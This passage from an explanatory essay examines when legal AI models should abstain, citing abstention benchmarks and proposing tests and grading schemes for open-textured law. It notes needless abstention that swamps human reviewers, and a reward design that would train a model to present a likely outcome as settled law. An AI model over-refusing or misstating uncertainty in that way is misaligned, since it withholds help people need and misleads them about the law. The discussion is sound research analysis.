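This suggests that even a small model can learn from labels when to answer "none of these", which is encouraging for a legal verifier. But Demir could create the labels by replacing a holding already known to be correct. He acknowledges that his study measures "a constructed absence", and that in practice the right authority can be missing for other reasons, such as when a later court has overruled it.

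### When a linked provision is missing

Statutes often rely on definitions in other documents. Under South Korean fire-safety law, for example, a floor counts as "windowless" if the area of its openings is no more than a thirtieth of its floor area. A separate decree on buildings defines floor area, measuring it from the centrelines of the walls. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used links like this to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions that need two provisions to answer. They dropped 1,076 draft questions that could be answered from the first provision alone.

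Each model answered the questions with neither provision, with only the first, and with both. One of the options was always that the question could not be answered with the information given. The table shows how often the models chose it:

| Model | Neither provision | First provision only | Both provisions | Right answer with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 72.1% | 13.4% | 85.2% |
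| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 54.4% | 4.5% | 86.1% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 16.0% | 52.3% | 8.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 51.3% | 5.7% | 79.5% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 4.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% | 84.5% |

Given only the first provision, the models should have abstained, but even GPT-4o failed to do so more than a quarter of the time. Given both provisions, GPT-4o abstained needlessly more often than the other models but answered only 1.3% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3-32B. All five models are older, and current ones may do better.

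Different instructions could explain much of why the models abstained more when given one of the two provisions than when given neither. Models given neither were instructed to choose the most appropriate answer. Models given one or both were instructed to rely only on the text provided and to abstain if the answer wasn't there.

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested four models on Taiwanese law and found that instructions had a large effect on how precisely they cited it. When the prompt allowed models to leave out the exact article number if they were unsure, three of them named the exact article in only about 5% of their responses. In 85.7% of their responses, these three still cited the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". This is abstention from ignorance, because the models were leaving out a detail they might not remember.

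Chae and colleagues also trained two of the Qwen models further on legal text. Both models then answered more questions correctly when given both provisions and when given neither, but abstained less often when given only the first. A developer who trains a model on statutes to improve its knowledge should therefore check that it still abstains when appropriate.

The scoring counts an answer from memory as a mistake. A model that sees only the first provision, but remembers that Korean law measures floor area from the centrelines, gets no credit for choosing the legally correct option. That makes sense for a test of whether models stick to their sources. But a "correct" abstention here means that the documents in the prompt don't settle the question, even though the law on floor area is clear.

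### Does training for reasoning make models abstain less?

Developers would probably build a legal model on one that already has reasoning training, so the effect of that training on abstention matters. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 leading models in 2025 on questions including some that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where developers train these models most. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

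*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that reasoning models can internally recognize, to some extent, that a question has no solution, but their answers often don't reflect this. If this explains part of the failure to abstain, rewarding abstention could bring out an ability that the models already have.

The gains reported in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* suggest that the loss is avoidable. The decline in 2025 may therefore have come from the rewards developers used rather than from reasoning itself.

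These studies are not about law. AbstentionBench includes questions that depend on subjective interpretation, which are closer to open texture than questions with a missing passage are. But the 24% is an average over all its question types, so we can't infer from it how reasoning training affects abstention on the subjective questions.

### The experiment that is missing

The legal studies differ in what should make a system abstain, but in all of them the law has an answer:

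| Study | Reason to abstain | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues | The program failed, or two runs disagreed | In SARA's expert encoding |
| Franzone and colleagues | The supporting passage was missing | In the removed passage |
| Demir | The right holding was missing | In the court's opinion |
| Chae and colleagues | A linked provision was missing | In the withheld provision |
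| *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* | The model was unsure of the article number | In the statute book |

The studies in the table test whether a model abstains because of missing evidence, solver failure or poor memory. None of them tests a question that the law itself leaves open, so a model could do well on all of them and still give a confident answer about the 25-day repair.

To test open texture, researchers would have to give the model all the relevant facts and law, so that nothing is missing. They would start with repairs that lawyers have confirmed are open to dispute, and use the previous section's changes to notice and rent. They would also change the law. For the 25-day repair, with proper notice and the rent paid, those versions could be:

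| Change to the case | Correct response |
|---|---|
| None | The law leaves this open |
| Section 9 defines "a reasonable time" as 14 days | Yes |
| The statute says that section 9 defines "a reasonable time", but the prompt omits section 9 | Ask for section 9 |

The versions with section 9 matter because they still contain the words "a reasonable time". When the prompt includes the definition, those words are no longer open. When the prompt mentions the definition but omits it, the case has the same structure as the Korean floor-area question, and the model should request the missing text. A model that has only learned to react to vague words would label the law open in all three versions.

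The researchers could then compare three copies of the same model. They would train one with a true-or-false verifier, one to abstain when a passage is missing, and one with a verifier that can answer true, false or undetermined. If the second copy did as well as the third on cases where the law is unsettled, developers could use existing methods and would not need to collect disputed cases for training. If the second copy instead gave definite answers, or kept asking for documents that don't exist, models would need separate training to abstain on unsettled law.

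They should also test the models on open terms absent from training. Dong and colleagues give the example of "normal wear and tear", which a landlord and a tenant would interpret differently, with both readings defensible. A model trained on "a reasonable time" might handle this phrase sensibly, or it might have learned only to be cautious about that one expression.

The number of different disputes matters more than the number of versions, because a model that misjudges one repair will probably misjudge several versions of it. The margin of error on a percentage could be as large as 14 points with 50 repairs, but would be about 5 with 400. Having five lawyers each spend ten minutes on each of 400 repairs would take about 333 hours in total, and more if many of the repairs turned out not to be disputed.

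This expense may help explain why researchers have studied missing evidence first. A program can remove a passage or swap a holding in thousands of questions without a lawyer's help, but deleting text can't turn a settled legal question into an open one.

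## Is abstaining the best response to an open standard?

Suppose the tenant in case 3 has found another home and must accept it today. She can't afford a lawyer. If a model tells her only that the law leaves her question open, the answer is correct, but she still doesn't know whether to move. The model could instead argue for one side, apply rules of interpretation, predict what a court would do, or explain what follows from each reading.

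### Who should make the choice?

The main argument for abstaining is that the choice between readings belongs to somebody with authority. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* illustrates this with an insurance dispute in which Judge Newsom consulted ChatGPT about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The word might mean changing the land for appearance, maintaining plants and other natural features, or altering the surroundings more generally. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings, weigh the policy considerations and publish reasons that others could criticise or challenge on appeal. ChatGPT gave an unqualified yes, and the opposite answer when prompted differently.

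Human lawyers also choose between readings, but one model answers many people, and they may treat its answer as final. If every tenant with a 25-day repair hears that she must stay, few will test the other reading in court.

*When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, 2026) makes a similar argument about three treaties on marine genetic resources. Suppose researchers use an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect samples on both sides of the boundary of a coastal state's waters. One treaty requires them to share benefits with the community, but excludes knowledge about resources from beyond national waters. Another covers the waters beyond that boundary, but doesn't settle how its benefit-sharing rules fit with the first treaty's. Nanda and colleagues want a system that presents such obligations side by side, gives a definite answer only where the treaties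 agree, and warns users that it may have missed some provisions. The best of the four models they cite found only 53% of the relevant provisions.

They argue that a hidden choice most harms people who can't check it, such as Indigenous communities and small island states. That seems right, but these people are also the least able to pay someone to resolve the conflict. A list of competing obligations helps them more than a refusal, though they still won't know whether to expect any money.

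The argument from authority is strongest when the model makes the decision itself, as in the fully automated decisions that most Spanish legal scholars reject. But an official's discretion may cover only a small part of a decision. In an example from Arias and colleagues, applicants for places in public homes for the elderly can get up to 90 points for income and health, and a team of professionals awards up to 10 more. If two applicants have 85 and 70 points before the team meets, a program can rank them, because the second can reach only 80. If the second has 78, the team has to decide, because its points could change the order.

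Advice is different because it isn't binding. If a model tells the tenant that 25 days was probably too long, her landlord can still sue and a court can still disagree. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also accepts that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. So a model's lack of authority to settle the law is a good reason not to present its opinion as settled law, but a weaker reason to withhold that opinion.

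### Checking the structure of the argument

Heydari and Leowald would let the model argue for a conclusion and have the verifier check how it argues. Their example is the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between the states. If a law regulates an activity because it substantially affects that commerce, the test from *United States v. Lopez* (1995) asks five questions:

1. Is the activity economic in nature?
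2. Does the law contain a "jurisdictional hook", which ties the conduct to movement between states?
3. Did Congress make express findings about the effect on interstate commerce?
4. Is the causal link to interstate commerce too weak?
5. Does the law enter a field traditionally reserved to the states?

These are the five slots from the third section, which the model fills with "supports", "opposes" or "neutral". The verifier checks that all five answers are present and in the right order, so that the later factors cannot justify the law if the activity is not economic. It also checks that the answers are consistent. If the second answer is "supports", the case belonged to a different category of commerce power and should not have reached this test.

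There are 243 ways to fill in the five answers, and the consistency check rules out 81 of them. In 54 of the remaining 162, the activity is not economic and the law fails. In the other 108, the checks leave the result to the model's judgment. The result therefore depends heavily on the first answer, but the verifier can't check whether that answer is right, so two models that disagree about it can both pass.

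Even the required order can be disputed. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity.

This approach solves a problem from the second section, where a grader that accepted only abstention would penalise a reasoned argument that 25 days was too long. A structural grader could reward that argument if it covered the tenant's hardship, the landlord's efforts and any other factors the case law requires. The tenant would get an argument she could send to her landlord, but she still wouldn't know whether a court would accept it.

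### Narrowing the readings

Lawyers use rules called *canons* to choose between readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these rules make language models agree more often. It used 56 principles adapted from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Five other models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with these principles. For 20 of the principles, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

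The team then told the judges how to interpret each of the five most disputed principles, using 5,000 conversations. They tested 12 instructions: a narrow reading, a broad reading and ten based on more specific canons. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges got no instruction, but instructions helped more with some principles than with others. For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", only a few of them helped.

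In a second experiment, a language model rewrote five principles to reduce disagreement between the 12 ways of interpreting them. He and colleagues measured disagreement by *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion divides evenly. Here are two of the results:

| Original principle | Entropy | Rewritten principle | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |
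| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |

An entropy of 0.413 is about what one dissenter among 12 would produce in every conversation, so the rewriting removed nearly all the disagreement.

But the second principle now requires something different. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original principle but satisfies the rewritten one. Since most ordinary conversations never mention torture, this change may explain much of the improvement. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests such changes are easy to miss.

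*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects to this work's aim of making the judges agree. Their disagreement may show that several readings are defensible, and forcing agreement would hide that. He et al. partly accept the point. They say they don't want to eliminate ambiguity entirely, and that greater consistency does not guarantee the result the rule-maker intended.

Whether the encoding of a statute should include a canon depends on who chose the canon. If the lease statute required courts to resolve doubts in the tenant's favour, the encoding should include that rule, and the answer in case 3 would become "yes". But a pro-tenant canon that the developer picks because it makes the answers consistent has the same fault as the invented 14-day limit. Canons can also conflict, as they did over whether neck pain is an illness.

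A clear rule would help the tenant more than anything else in this section, because she could apply it herself right away. But only a legislature or a court can make one.

### Predicting the court

A model could tell the tenant how likely she is to win. This approach has a precedent in the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defined the law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, tested how well outcomes could be predicted in 102,721 American civil cases. At each filing, their system estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were one of its main inputs. Overall, 61% of the forecasts were correct. If the test cases had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection, always predicting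 the most common outcome, a loss for the plaintiff, would be right about 44% of the time. When the system gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time.

A confident forecast could therefore be very useful to the tenant, but she may not get one. Property disputes were among the least predictable, and more detailed information helped little in unpredictable cases. She also has no court filings yet, only her own account.

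A forecast also reflects influences other than the law. Lera and colleagues included the past success of the law firms on each side, and counted dismissals on procedural grounds as losses. A tenant without a lawyer might get an unfavorable forecast because people in her position often miss deadlines, even if judges tend to think 25 days is too long.

The result may also depend on the judge. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether models can predict a particular judge's answer from that judge's earlier opinions. Every case in the test has a majority opinion and a dissent with opposite answers. A model with no information about the judge gives the same answer for both, so it is right exactly half the time.

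Still, a rough probability can help someone who has to act. Using the invented costs from the seventh section, suppose leaving wrongly costs the tenant $1,000 and staying needlessly costs her $400. If *q* is the probability that a court would call the repair late, leaving costs 1,000(1 − *q*) on average and staying costs 400*q*. Leaving is cheaper when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%:

| Chance that a court calls the repair late | Average cost of leaving | Average cost of staying |
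|---|---|---|
| 60% | $400 | $240 |
| 80% | $200 | $320 |

In both rows, a competent lawyer could argue either side, so the correct verdict would be "the law leaves this open". But the tenant should stay in the first case and leave in the second.

The model should label the probability as a forecast and explain what it is based on. If the model has no comparable cases, it should say that it can't estimate the probability rather than invent a figure such as 60%.

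### Giving the result under each reading

The model can also explain what would happen if a court found the delay too long and if it didn't. The verifier needs this information anyway to recognise a justified abstention. The system for Madrid school places can already produce it by running student 3's case with and without *force majeure*.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes what people lose without such an explanation. The US tax authority's online assistant asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers may rely on the result and learn later that courts disagree. A short explanation of why the case could go either way would warn them.

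Two readings listed side by side can look equally likely even if nine judges in ten would choose the same one. The tenant also can't tell from a list of results what to do, but she can see how much she could lose, which may be enough for her to decide. If the penalty is more than she could ever pay, she may choose to stay whatever the odds. She could also ask her landlord to release her from the lease in writing, which would make the legal question irrelevant.

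### Combining the responses

For the tenant, the best answer probably combines several of these:

> The statute doesn't say how long "a reasonable time" is, and lawyers could argue either way about 25 days. If a court found the delay too long, you could leave without penalty. Otherwise you would owe about $1,000. From similar cases, I'd estimate a 60% chance that a court would agree with you, but that is only a forecast. Unless you can accept that risk, I'd stay for now and ask your landlord today to release you in writing.

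The parts of this answer need different kinds of grading:

| Part of the response | What the grader needs |
|---|---|
| "The law leaves this open" | The verifier's verdict |
| Result under each reading | The encoding, run once for each reading |
| Argument for one side | A list of required steps |
| Canon that the law prescribes | A change to the encoding, but no new reward |
| Forecast | Court outcomes and a proper scoring rule |
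| Advice to leave, stay or see a lawyer | The user's costs and the help available |

The verifier can grade the first two together, and a structural check can add credit for an argument. The forecast needs its own field and reward, because rewarding the verdict for matching court outcomes can train the model to give the wrong one. Suppose the verifier gives "open" 1 and "yes" 0, and the developer adds a second reward for matching the court's eventual decision. If courts side with the tenant in 60% of such cases, the second reward averages 0.6 for "yes" and 0 for "open". With equal weights, "open" still scores higher, 1 to 0.6. If the second reward has double weight, "yes" scores higher, 1.2 to 1, and the model learns to present a likely outcome as settled law.

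The advice doesn't need its own training reward, because the service that runs the model can choose the advice afterwards, as described in the seventh section. The service can then stop recommending a lawyer to people who can't get one.

### What happens to escalated cases?

Escalation only helps if somebody is there to take the case. An official deciding on a benefit can make the choice that the law leaves open, but the tenant has no such official to turn to before she goes to court. Telling her to ask a lawyer is therefore useful only if an advice service has one available.

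Some calculations leave out much of the work of human review. Demir's cost formula, described in the previous section, includes a review only if the right holding was in the list. But about 31% of his questions had no right holding in the list, and even a perfect system would send all of those to a person.

Suppose a tenants' service gets 10,000 questions a month, 5% of them open, and an adviser needs 20 minutes for each escalated case. The 500 open cases take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the model also abstains needlessly on 10% of the other 9,500, it adds 950 cases and 317 hours. About two-thirds of the queue would then be questions the model should have answered, and tenants with open cases would wait behind them. Nanda and colleagues argue that flagging contested cases makes human oversight meaningful because reviewers can see which answers need scrutiny, but much of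 that benefit would be lost if most flagged cases didn't need it.

The decisions in these cases could help improve the encoding. In the training process that Heydari and Leowald propose, experts' corrections become new examples and tests. This is safe when an expert fixes a clear mistake, such as "at least 60 days" where the statute has "more than 60". But if an expert decides that a reasonable time is 21 days, every later program must reproduce her view to pass the tests. A developer could prevent this by adding a correction to the tests only if it cites a statute, a binding ruling or another source with legal authority.

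Other decisions could go into a separate record, with the facts, the reasons, the office that decided and the result of any appeal. Each entry should cover only the case decided. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* notes that some judges deliberately settle only the dispute before them, so that later courts can reconsider the wider question. Similarly, an entry could read "25 days was too long for this tenant, who had no heating in January", without making 25 days a general limit. Where the law gives officials a real choice, as with the Madrid schools' extra criteria, one school's decision doesn't bind another.

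The record could still help forecast what a particular office will do. If officials reach opposite results on similar facts, that is some evidence that the law is open, though agreement between them may only reflect an office habit.

Rule-makers could also use the record to find where a rule needs clarifying. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who wrote the policy, who can then clarify it. A housing office can't rewrite the statute, but it could send the legislature a list of disputed repairs.

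Officials who see the model's forecast before they decide may follow it. If their decisions then become training data, the model will seem to get better at predicting them, partly because its own forecasts influenced them. The developer can reduce this problem by hiding the forecast in a random share of cases and using only those cases to train and test the model.
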